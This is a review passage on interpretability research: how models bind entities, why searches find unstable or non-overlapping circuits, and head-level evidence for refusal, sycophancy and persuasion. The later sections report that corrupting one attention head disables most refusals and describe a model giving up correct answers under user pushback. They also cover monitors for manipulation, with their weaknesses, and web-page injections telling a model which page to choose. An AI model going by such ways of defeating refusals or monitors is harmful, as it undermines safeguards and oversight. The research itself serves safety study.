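However, two quite different methods agree on name order. The grouping algorithm puts most of GPT-2's ABBA prompts in one group and most of its BABA prompts in another, and ACC++ does much the same without using attribution scores for the answer. In Llama and Qwen, ABBA and BABA prompts end up in the same group. This supports Franco and colleagues' finding that the importance of name order depends on the model.

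### Three ways to retrieve the same answer

Entity binding is a case where researchers have identified the competing mechanisms and measured when each one matters. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by a question about one of the pairs. Earlier work had suggested that models find the answer by its position, for example by working out that the question is about the second pair and then fetching the name from it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found three mechanisms:

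- The *positional* mechanism looks up the pair by its place in the list.
- The *lexical* mechanism looks for the word in the question and retrieves whatever goes with it.
- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer, which the model has worked out earlier.

The reflexive mechanism solves a problem with reading order, although it seems redundant. In "Ann loves pie", the model processes "Ann" before "pie", so it can't store "pie" at "Ann". When asked who loves pie, it therefore can't find "Ann" by looking for a name marked with "pie".

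To separate the mechanisms, the researchers designed pairs of prompts on which each one predicts a different answer:

| | List | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? |
| Altered prompt | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? |

Researchers took the residual stream at the last position of the altered prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, and copied it into a run on the original prompt. If the copied information is a position (second), the model should answer "jam". If it is the word "Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it is a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie". If the copying has no effect, the model should answer "tea".

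In Gemma-2 2B, with lists of 20 groups of three items, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer for the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There the model relied more on the lexical mechanism when the answer came at the end of its group, and on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came at the beginning. Many of the remaining answers came from places close to the one the positional mechanism indicated, which suggests that the positional signal becomes less precise in the middle of a long list. The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

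An average over all positions would therefore describe a blend that fits neither the ends of the list nor the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead built a formula in which the balance depends on position. If the three mechanisms point to places $p$, $l$ and $r$ in the list, the score for the answer at place $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i;\,p,\sigma_p^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[l]\,\mathbf 1\{i=l\} + w_{\text{ref}}[r]\,\mathbf 1\{i=r\}.$$

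The first term is a bell curve around $p$ whose width varies along the list. The other two each raise the score of a single answer, by an amount that depends on its place. The researchers compared the formula's predictions with the answers of Gemma-2 2B, using lists with three items per group and a similarity measure on which 1 is a perfect match:

| Mechanisms in the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer third |
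|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, as an exact place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasize that the full formula scores 0.95 while an exact positional mechanism scores 0.44, which is worse than guessing evenly among all the places (0.50). Much of the gap between 0.95 and 0.44 comes from treating position as exact. A blurred positional mechanism alone scores 0.69 to 0.84, so the other two mechanisms add a good deal, but less than the first comparison suggests.

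The formula also describes averages, because the researchers ran 150 interventions for each combination of $p$, $l$ and $r$ and averaged the resulting probabilities before fitting it. As with Oskin's attention shares, the averaging means that the fit of 0.95 doesn't show whether the model blends the mechanisms on every prompt or relies on different ones on different prompts.

The experiment also puts the three mechanisms in conflict, whereas on an ordinary prompt they all point to the same answer. The percentages therefore show which mechanism determines the answer when they conflict, not how much worse the model would do on an ordinary prompt if one of them failed.

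Rai and colleagues' circuits for different list positions only partly fit this account. Their grouping algorithm separates the first and last of eight items from the others and mixes those in the middle, as expected if the ends work differently. But in Qwen, the circuits for the first and last items overlap less than those for any other pair of positions, although they should be similar if both items depend mainly on position. The first item's circuit scores 0.75 on the fourth item but only 0.27 on the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth item's own circuit. The model may use different components to find the start and the end of a list, in which case the term "positional" would cover two mechanisms.

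## Tests in which different circuits did the same job

A circuit search can find different circuits for two groups of prompts because the model handles the groups differently, or because more than one circuit can satisfy the search. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues separated these possibilities in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by varying how common the words in a prompt are, which shouldn't affect the computation.

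### Copying common and rare words

Each prompt had five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The correct next word was the sixth word. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band in the training data of the Pythia models. In a fifth, control condition, they came from all four bands in natural proportions. The researchers found circuits with ACDC, a method that goes through the model's edges and drops each one that barely affects the output. They used three sets of prompts per condition in each of five models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and so found 75 circuits.

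The circuits differed by band. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. The gap was 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points across the five models and statistically reliable in all of them. Circuits for rarer words were larger in every model but the smallest. In the largest model, rare-word circuits got 92% of common-word prompts right, while common-word circuits got 72% of rare-word prompts right. These results might seem to show that the model has extra machinery for rare words.

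But repeating the search within a single band changed the circuits almost as much as switching bands did. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three runs on the same band. Yet in every model, the circuits' performance on the other runs' prompts was within 2% of their performance on their own.

In every model above 70 million parameters, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all five and a full circuit. The edges common to all five did much worse on their own, reaching 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. One would expect this if the model has several interchangeable routes and each search keeps a different one.

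In another test, the researchers added the edges specific to one band to the strict core. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 points on the others, while the same number of random edges added 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the band itself. The paper describes the added edges as found in a single condition, but the gain in every model equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. The researchers may therefore have added all of the band's remaining edges, including those it shares with some other bands, which would make the gains on other bands less surprising.

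The heads were more stable than the edges. In the largest model, all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the answer belong to the strict core. Accuracy rose by 85 percentage points when the researchers kept all the outgoing edges of the core's components instead of only the selected ones. A circuit defined by its heads can therefore pass a test that a circuit defined by its edges fails, and on this task a label such as "induction head" is a better summary than any one circuit diagram.

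Bayat Makou and colleagues also copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another, and counted how often the model then gave the first prompt's answer. It did so at least 94% of the time in the models above 70 million parameters, and the rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between pairs of prompts from the same band and pairs from different bands. But these figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was late in every model (layer 21 of 24 in the largest). The model has probably computed the answer by then, so copying it would succeed even if the model computed its answers differently on the two prompts.

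One difference between the bands did hold up. The model's best guess, read off after each layer, settles 61–72% of the way through the model for common words and 78–90% for rare ones. The researchers don't know why.

In the study's data, pooling models also produces a misleading result. The share of a circuit's edges that appear in every condition correlates at 0.96 with the circuit's relative size across all the models, but the average correlation within single models is 0.01.

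### Could the test have found two mechanisms?

A test that never detects a difference would also have found broad transfer, so Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a positive control. They trained ten tiny transformers on a task with two rules. The first token indicated whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads in the last three layers damaged only the copying, and removing the MLPs in those layers damaged only the memorised answers.

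The usual procedure found the difference in all six. Circuits for different rules shared 21% of their combined edges, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the procedure can detect two mechanisms that use different components, but this control doesn't show whether it could detect two that use the same heads.

The researchers estimate that their transfer test has an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for circuits on their own band. They found advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. They attribute these to the way they replaced activations, because the advantages vanish when they set the removed edges to zero instead. But zeroing also leaves the three largest models near chance, with little to compare. When they substituted average activations,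 the advantages in those three models were about 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant. The results are about as consistent with a small amount of specialisation as with none.

A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Transfer was 94–99%, and only one model showed a significant own-band advantage (1.9 points). Bayat Makou and colleagues make no claims about specialisation at particular token positions, because ACDC doesn't separate positions, or about features inside a component.

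### Noise in the search

Some of the instability comes from the scores that searches rely on. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact edge effects for GPT-2 small, and the standard deviation was often about half the mean. For attribution scores, which approximate these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds considerable noise.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated a circuit search on 100 random resamples of the same prompts. On average across three models and three tasks, a pair of the resulting circuits shared 56% of their combined edges. The figure was 79% for fresh sets of prompts and 80% for paraphrases, though the paraphrase average covers only two of the three tasks. This ordering is odd, because two resamples of one dataset shouldn't normally differ more than two new datasets of the same size. They tentatively suggest that researchers call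 a circuit stable only if the overlap between resamples is above 80%.

Changing the search settings could produce circuits with almost no overlap. In a small Llama model, two versions of the attribution method found IOI circuits of six and nine edges that shared only one edge. However, each circuit disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. Neither explains how the model does the task, so the lack of overlap isn't evidence of two mechanisms.

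Méloux and colleagues distinguish this kind of instability, which more data or better estimates might remove, from non-identifiability, in which several explanations would fit equally well even with unlimited data. Their experiments measure instability but can't establish non-identifiability.

### Circuits designed not to overlap

A more direct way to look for non-identifiability is to find one good circuit and then search for another that avoids its edges. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 small on the IOI task in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They used gradient descent to choose edges that solve the task with every other edge set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits. Chen and colleagues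 call this close to chance, though two random circuits of the same sizes would share only about 46.

They also prove that if the model responds roughly linearly, distinct circuits with almost the same output must exist. The number of possible sets of edges grows so fast with model size that many sets must add up to nearly the same result.

They interpret this to mean that several mechanisms for the task are active side by side in the normal model, but one of their own measurements casts doubt on this. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. If the second circuit worked independently inside the model, accuracy should have stayed high. Either the 96 edges the circuits share are crucial, or the remaining edges in the model interfere with the second circuit.

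The overlap between circuits also depends on what they have to reproduce. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to pick the right one of two names with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The lowest overlap between two runs was 6% for the first kind and 34% for the second. Many sets of edges can pick the right name because that requirement is easy to meet.

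Across 20 searches with the overlap penalty, the circuits still all shared 11 edges, whereas random circuits of that size would have shared none. Those 11 edges alone gave an accuracy above 90%, and three of them alone gave 86.7%. These three edges form a single path from the input, through the first MLP layer and the values of head 10.7, to the output.

Head 10.7 is one of the IOI circuit's negative name movers. The three-edge circuit keeps only the head's values, so the prompt can't affect where the head attends, and it should attend equally to every token. Since the head lowers the logit of names it attends to, and the wrong name occurs twice, it would usually lower the wrong name's logit more. If this is how the circuit works, it solves the task by counting names. In the full model, the same head attends mainly to the right name and hurts performance by lowering that name's logit, so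 a circuit can be accurate without doing what the model does.

Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are unnecessary. When they searched for circuits that avoided all three, they found none above 80% accuracy for the whole task, but they found good circuits for ABBA and BABA prompts separately. Splitting the prompts also makes the task easier, though, because the right name is then always in the same place, so a circuit doesn't need to detect which name repeats.

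### When the same components keep turning up

Li and Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how far single-prompt circuits have the same members. For each prompt $i$, they take the $K$% of components with the highest attribution scores as its circuit $C_i$. The task circuit $S_P$ contains every component that appears in at least $P$% of these. Their measure is the average share of a single-prompt circuit that the task circuit covers:

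$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

Suppose three prompts have the circuits {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b}. With $P = 50$, the task circuit is {a, b}, which covers all of the first and third circuits and half of the second, so reuse is 83%.

The experiments covered five models and six tasks, with 1,000 prompts per task. For $K = 10$ and $P = 50$, a gradient-based attribution method, EAP-IG, gave a median reuse of 88.6% when the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and 3.9% when they were individual MLP neurons. A second method, RelP, gave 78.4% and 4.5%. Under a stricter threshold, which requires a component to appear in every prompt's circuit, mean reuse for heads and MLP blocks falls to 38.5% with EAP-IG.

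High reuse here often reflects MLP blocks more than heads. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG task circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, and each single-prompt circuit can hold about 23 components. A method that ranked every MLP block above every head but ordered the blocks randomly would include each block in 88% of the circuits. Every block would then pass the 50% threshold, and reuse would be 100%.

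The recurring components also weren't specific to their task. Under EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing a different task's circuit. The difference was 5.4 points under RelP, and about 27 to 29 points for neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, only three of them heads. One of the three mostly attends to the start of the text, and the other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task. Addition was an exception, because removing the components in its circuit but not in another task's cut accuracy on addition by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

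Stable membership in a circuit therefore doesn't show that the mechanism is stable. For example, head 9.9 belongs to the IOI circuit for both name orders, but largely different signals direct its attention in each. Low reuse of neurons isn't good evidence of different mechanisms either. Many of the hundreds of thousands of neurons are similarly useful, so small changes in their scores can replace most of those selected. Removing the few neurons that did recur still hurt performance a lot on most tasks.

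Which components were in a circuit depended more on the attribution method than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

### Models whose computation is known

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the exact computation, so a head that looks confusing might be doing several jobs or part of a job that it shares with other heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) avoids this problem by training transformers on artificial sequences generated by several independent hidden processes, because the best way to predict such sequences is known exactly. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives the background prediction that a model which represents these processes separately will keep each one in its own perpendicular part of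 the residual stream.

It might seem natural for each process to have its own heads as well. But correct prediction fixes only the total that all the heads together write about a process, not how they divide the work. Suppose a process requires adding 4 times the information at the current token, subtracting 2 times the information one token back, and adding the information two tokens back. Attention weights can't be negative and a head's output matrix is fixed, so one head can't both add and subtract the same information. Two heads can do it in many ways, including these:

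| | Current token | One back | Two back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 1, head A | +4 | 0 | +1 |
| Solution 1, head B | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Solution 2, head A | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| Solution 2, head B | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Total in both | +4 | −2 | +1 |

Head A ignores the previous token in the first solution but gives it 29% of its attention in the second. Head B writes twice as much in the second solution as in the first. All the per-head scores would differ, although the two models compute the same thing.

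In the trained models, some heads specialised in one process, some worked with other heads on a single process, and some contributed to several. The arrangement depended on the processes, the number of heads and the course of training. When individual attention patterns were unreadable, combining each head's pattern with what it writes and summing over heads recovered the expected computation. These results show how work is divided among heads, but they don't show that a trained head changes jobs from one prompt to the next.

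### Two studies of prompt format

Two other studies from 2026 tested whether the same heads handle a task when the prompt presents it differently, and their results seem to conflict.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two styles of prompt: instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", and lists of examples that end in a new case. The researchers translated each head's output into the words it most promotes, and found that some heads promote words that name the task. For example, head 16.25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "cities" in both styles when the task is to name a capital, and "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. On average over 17 tasks, the two styles shared 73% of these heads.

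Yang and colleagues set a low threshold for counting a head as shared between styles. One of its top ten words had to describe the task on at least 10% of the prompts in each style. But they also tested what the heads do by averaging their activations over prompts in one style, scaling them up, and patching them into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Activations from the two styles improved accuracy by similar amounts, while activations from a related task had much less effect.

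The heads also wrote more strongly on prompts that the model answered correctly, and amplifying them corrected some of the model's wrong answers. This looks like one mechanism whose strength varies from prompt to prompt.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) ranked attention heads by their average causal effect, which they measured by patching across seven relations, such as antonyms, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. For a given relation, the combined output of the top heads pointed in nearly unrelated directions for open questions and multiple choice. The researchers then ranked the heads by how consistently their outputs reflected the relation across formats. In each of four models, the top five heads in the two rankings did not overlap, and the top 20 shared at most four.

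The researchers took antonym activations from multiple-choice prompts and added the output of each set of heads to a prompt asking about "salty". The causally important heads raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points, while the consistent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points.

Patching activations from one format into another still identified the same heads as causally important, but what those heads write depends on the format. A high average effect correctly identifies the heads but does not show that their output varies.

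The two studies can both be right. Yang and colleagues selected heads for naming the task, while Opiełka and colleagues selected heads for their effect on the answer. Yang and colleagues also report that the outputs of the heads they selected behave differently from the vectors that other researchers build from causally important heads. The formats also differ, since instructions and examples both call for the same next word, whereas a multiple-choice prompt may call for a bracket. The output of a head that helps produce the next token has to reflect this difference. The studies would conflict if the heads that name the task stopped doing so in multiple-choice prompts.

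### Which results really conflict

Much of the evidence that models use several mechanisms is compatible with the frequency-band study because it concerns other tasks or smaller units. In a long list of pairs, how well the model can look up an item by position depends on the item's place, so it makes sense for the model to use different mechanisms. But a rare word calls for the same copying rule as a common one. The signals that reach head 9.9 differ by direction within the residual stream, and Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't test at that level of detail.

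Researchers disagree about what it means when a circuit transfers from one version of a task to another but not the other way. Rai and colleagues treat a circuit's failure on another version as a sign that mechanisms vary within the task, and most of the failures they found were in one direction only. By their standard, common-word circuits in the largest Pythia model would probably fail on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute that asymmetry to size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and include most of the edges in the common-word ones. Size can't explain Rai and colleagues' results, because all their circuits had the same share of the model's edges, but an unlucky search for circuits still could. Finding several circuits for each version, using different prompts, and testing circuits for the same version on one another's prompts would show how often transfer fails when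 the task hasn't changed.

Chen et al. and Bayat Makou et al. both found many working circuits for one task, but Chen et al. infer several mechanisms from this and Bayat Makou et al. infer only one. Accuracy can't show which interpretation is right. For two IOI circuits, a researcher could change the names and their positions separately, as Wang et al. did in the full model, and check whether the intermediate steps in each circuit respond as the model's do. If they do in both circuits, the circuits are probably two descriptions of one mechanism. A circuit that responds differently may solve the task in a way the model doesn't.

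## Claims about heads behind refusal, sycophancy and persuasion

A developer might argue that a model will keep refusing harmful requests because the heads responsible are intact, or plan to catch manipulation by monitoring a few heads. Both the argument and the plan have to hold up on individual prompts, including unusual ones. Researchers have identified heads for refusal, sycophancy and persuasion in open models, mostly by ranking all heads on a score averaged over many prompts, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these heads than for others.

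### Refusal

In an early search for safety heads, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, removed one head at a time and measured how much the model's output changed on a harmful query. Their score, called Ships, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output distributions with and without the head:

$$\text{Ships}(q,h) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(q)\;\|\;p(q;\,h \text{ removed})\big).$$

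The score is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so a head whose removal makes refusal more likely can score as high as one whose removal makes it less likely. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals are so uniform that any change probably means a shift towards compliance.

To score a head on a whole dataset, they took the model's final-layer activations on all the harmful queries, extracted the main patterns of variation, and measured the angle by which removing the head shifted those patterns. This score is not an average of the single-query values, but like them it has no sign.

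They removed heads in two ways, by making a head attend equally to every earlier token or by shrinking its output almost to zero. The table shows the rise in the share of harmful queries that Llama-2-7b-chat answered, on two sets of queries, averaged over removals of one to five heads:

| Choice of heads | Equal attention | Output near zero |
|---|---|---|
| One choice for the whole dataset | +0.68, +0.63 | +0.02, 0.00 |
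| A separate choice for each query | +0.46, +0.50 | +0.22, +0.30 |

Shrinking the heads' output had a sizeable effect only when the researchers chose heads separately for each query. Different heads may matter for different queries, in which case choosing one set for the whole dataset would miss most of them. But choosing separately for each query also gives more chances to find heads whose removal happens to break that refusal.

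With equal attention, changing one head for the whole dataset raised the share of answered queries by 0.63 and 0.58. Since the model either answers a query or doesn't, a rise of 0.63 means at least 63% of the queries switched from refusal to a harmful answer. An average of yes-or-no outcomes therefore does support a claim about most of the prompts tested.

It is less clear what the head normally does. Shrinking the output of the top-scoring head under that method changed the shares by only +0.01 and −0.01, and the two methods' lists of top ten heads barely overlap. Zhou and colleagues infer that safety heads extract crucial information from the query, and that other components can hide the loss of a head's output. Another possibility is that equal attention adds a disruptive signal. In a similar case, Oskin did more damage by spreading a Mistral head's sink attention over other tokens than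 by switching the head off. Scores on general tasks fell little, which counts against a broad disruption. The data show that corrupting one head's attention can disable most refusals, but they don't show that the model needs the head's output to refuse.

*SafeSeek* (2026) gives a different formula for Ships, the average drop in the probability of refusal with negative drops set to zero:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\!\big(0,\; P(\text{refusal}\mid x_n) - P(\text{refusal}\mid x_n;\,h\text{ removed})\big).$$

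If removing a head lowers the probability of refusal by 0.4 on half the prompts and raises it by 0.4 on the other half, the ordinary average is 0 and this one is 0.2. The formula prevents cancellation, but it also discards evidence that the head sometimes works against refusal. Noise alone gives a positive score, as it does with mean absolute effects.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) show that the kind of refusal matters too. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. A set might include a request for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, a request for a real person's private number, and, for each, a similar prompt that the model should answer. They kept only sets on which all six of their models refused and answered as intended, so their averages leave out borderline cases.

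For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference in activations between the refused prompts and their answerable counterparts. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. They then scored each head by how far it moved the activations along a direction $\hat d$, averaged over the sets:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h(x_n^{\text{refused}}) - h(x_n^{\text{answerable}})\big)\cdot \hat d .$$

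Most heads scored near zero, some scored highly for both kinds of refusal, and fewer scored highly for only one. Cancellation could explain some of the scores near zero.

The researchers removed the ten heads most aligned with the part of the direction specific to missing knowledge. In Llama and Qwen, this generally reduced movement along that direction more on knowledge prompts than on safety prompts. In Gemma, it increased the movement on safety prompts. The effects would therefore partly cancel in a Gemma average that pooled the two kinds of refusal.

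These removals changed a quantity inside the model. Son and colleagues made the models refuse more often by adding the directions to the residual stream, but this tests the directions, not the heads. They don't claim to have found the full circuit. The head scores are a reasonable guide to where to look for refusal mechanisms, but they don't measure how often a model would stop refusing without those heads.

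### Sycophancy

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied what happens when a model answers correctly and the user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on each head's activations to tell whether the model gave in, then ranked the heads by the probe's accuracy. This accuracy is an average over dialogues, and a high value shows that a head's activations contain information about the outcome, but not that the model uses it.

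To test the heads' influence, they shifted the activations of the top-ranked heads along the probes' directions. The share of correct first answers that the model abandoned fell from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma-3-4B and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. Random shifts raised the share to 45.1% in Gemma but lowered it to 42.7% in Llama, so about a third of Llama's improvement may not depend on the probes' directions.

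The accuracy of the second answer rose by similar amounts in the two models. But this accuracy combines two behaviours, keeping a right answer and correcting a wrong one, which one can separate using the published rates:

| Percentage of all questions | Kept a right answer, before and after | Corrected a wrong answer, before and after | Second answer right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 31.1, 35.9 | 11.5, 17.7 | 42.6, 53.6 |
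| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0, 38.4 | 12.2, 10.9 | 37.2, 49.3 |

The whole gain in Llama came from keeping right answers, while more than half of the gain in Gemma came from correcting wrong ones, which is useful but isn't resistance to pressure. Gemma's share of abandoned answers fell by 7.6 percentage points on MMLU questions but only 0.9 on ARC, a set of science questions.

Genadi and colleagues then compared the 32 Gemma heads with the highest probe accuracy with the 32 lowest. For each head, they averaged the attention from the model's apology and second answer to each part of the dialogue. The high-accuracy heads attended mostly to the later parts, including the user's objection and the apology, while the low-accuracy heads spread their attention more evenly. The researchers suggest that the high-accuracy heads make the model give too much weight to the objection.

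The later parts are also the closest, so heads that simply attend to recent tokens would produce the same pattern. Once the model has started to apologise, attention to the apology may also be a result of giving in rather than a cause. A more informative test would measure each head's attention just before the reply begins and compare dialogues in which the model gives in with those in which it doesn't. Genadi and colleagues treat the attention patterns as correlations.

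### Persuasion

The causal evidence is stronger in Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. They gave four models multiple-choice questions with either a neutral sentence or an argument for a particular wrong answer. Llama-3-8B answered wrongly after 47% of the arguments on questions it had otherwise got right. The researchers then copied one head's output at a time from the neutral run into the persuaded run and measured the rise in the right answer's probability:

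| Model | Head | Average rise, percentage points | Pairs of prompts | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.24 | 47.3 | 277 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29.11 | 65.7 | 142 | 40 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 18.19 | 36.4 | 483 | 77 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.31 | 36.1 | 373 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.29 | 28.4 | 373 | 62 |

In Llama, the next-best head produced a rise of only 12.0 points. Sun and colleagues call these "decision heads" and infer that their effect "persists across all samples", but an average can't show that. A probability can't rise by more than 100 points, so head 17.24, with an average rise of 47.3 points, must help on at least 47.3% of the pairs. But it could restore the right answer on about half of them and do nothing on the rest.

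The pairs are also a selected group. The researchers used only questions that all four models normally answered correctly, only arguments that changed the answer to the intended wrong one, and only cases where the model's choice led by at least 10 percentage points both times. For Llama, 277 of 1,179 pairs passed. The averages therefore exclude close decisions and arguments that the model resisted.

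The study does show individual prompts for the heads' outputs. The outputs of head 17.24 form four clusters, one for each answer option. When persuasion succeeds, the output typically jumps from the right option's cluster to the wrong one's. When it fails, the output stays near the right option's cluster. Copying only the head's attention pattern raised the right answer's probability by 42.1 points, so most of the effect comes from where the head attends. This fits the researchers' explanation that the head copies whichever option it attends to and that persuasive text redirects its attention.

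They then used 500 pairs of prompts per model in which extra context legitimately settles an ambiguous question, and this time they reported how many decisions changed. Copying head 17.24's output from the informative prompt to the ambiguous one raised the right answer's probability by 41.0 points on average. It changed Llama's decision on 44.6% of pairs, but changing this head alone left the decision the same on the other 55.4%.

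In Qwen, head 24.29 moved the logit difference by 11.3, slightly more than Gemma's top head did. But it changed only 6.0% of decisions, compared with 47.4% for Gemma's. The other answer had started with an average lead of 22.8 logits in Qwen, so even a shift this large was usually too small to change the decision.

Qwen's two heads also interact, so their individual averages understate their combined effect. In a separate run on the persuasion questions, copying each head alone gave rises of 28.0 and 36.0 points, which sum to 64.0, while copying both gave a rise of 79.7 points.

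The decision heads aren't specific to manipulation, because they also respond to good evidence. A monitor that treated redirected attention as a sign of manipulation could raise an alarm whenever a user supplied a useful fact. Sun and colleagues also trained a small correction to the heads' keys, which raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points across the models and preserved at least 95% of the decisions on neutral prompts. But the correction preserved fewer decisions on another task, in which models choose the best of four web pages and one page may contain an instruction to choose it. When no page contained such an instruction, the correction preserved only 68–82% of decisions.

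### Four kinds of evidence for a head's role

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether the evidence that researchers usually give for a head's role is enough to show that it carries a particular computation. Quirke distinguishes four properties:

- **Selective necessity:** removing the head damages one kind of task more than others.
- **Decodability:** a probe can read information about the task from the head's activation.
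- **Reversibility:** after removal, restoring the head's own activation on the same prompt repairs the damage.
- **Transfer:** moving the activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model perform the original one.

The experiments covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. There were 25 prompts of each kind, plus 25 factual questions for comparison. If $\Delta_f(h)$ is the fall in the right answer's log-probability on task $f$ when head $h$ is removed, the head's selectivity on task $t$ is

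$$s_h = \Delta_t(h) - \max_{f \ne t}\Delta_f(h).$$

In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, Quirke found five heads that were clearly selective as a group. Probes on such groups identified the kind of task with 76% to 93% accuracy. Restoring activations then showed when each head mattered. Some heads repaired the damage at the prompt's positions, and others did so only at the answer's positions.

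The heads failed the transfer test even when they had passed the other three. For example, head 0.0 of Qwen2.5-7B was selective for clock times, and restoring it at prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke copied its activation from a prompt about adding hours into one about subtracting them, which raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 1.21. The rise was even larger, at 1.34, when the first prompt also asked for subtraction, so the head had carried over general context from that prompt, not the operation.

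Quirke highlights eight heads or groups that passed the first three tests, with the repair applied at prompt positions. For three of them, control activations had similarly broad effects. For the other five, the transfer barely changed the score or moved it the wrong way. Full transfer tests covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and none produced a clean transfer.

Patching the top five heads together can hide what each one does. These are the results for the digit task in Llama-3-8B, including three of the five heads:

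| Head | Damage when removed | Share repaired at prompt positions | Share repaired at answer positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.19 | 0.177 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.118 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| 14.12 | 0.103 | 0.10 | 1.19 |
| All five together | 0.545 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

Head 0.5 matters while the model reads the prompt, and heads 28.19 and 14.12 matter while it produces the answer. None of the three matters at both stages, although the group's result suggests heads that do. Moving all five activations between prompts raised the score of the other prompt's answer by 0.16, but moving head 0.5 alone raised it by only 0.001. The group's result would therefore have been misleading about head 0.5, which looked most likely to carry the requested computation.

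Whether a head looks selective can also depend on the measure. Qwen's head 23.12 looked selective for arithmetic when Quirke measured log-probability. In a larger test that counted exact answers, removing the head eliminated 9.2% of the model's answers on 120 arithmetic prompts, but up to 10.0% on other tasks.

The transfer test may have missed some real computations, so the failed transfers don't prove that the heads carry no reusable ones. As a check, Quirke added a known task vector to prompts that didn't specify the task, and the success rate rose from 27% to 80%. But the same vector never overrode an explicit instruction to do something else, which is what the head activations had to do. In a small model trained on addition and subtraction, an override worked in one of three training runs. A head can also have a consistent role, such as keeping track of the prompt's context, without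 carrying an operation that works elsewhere.

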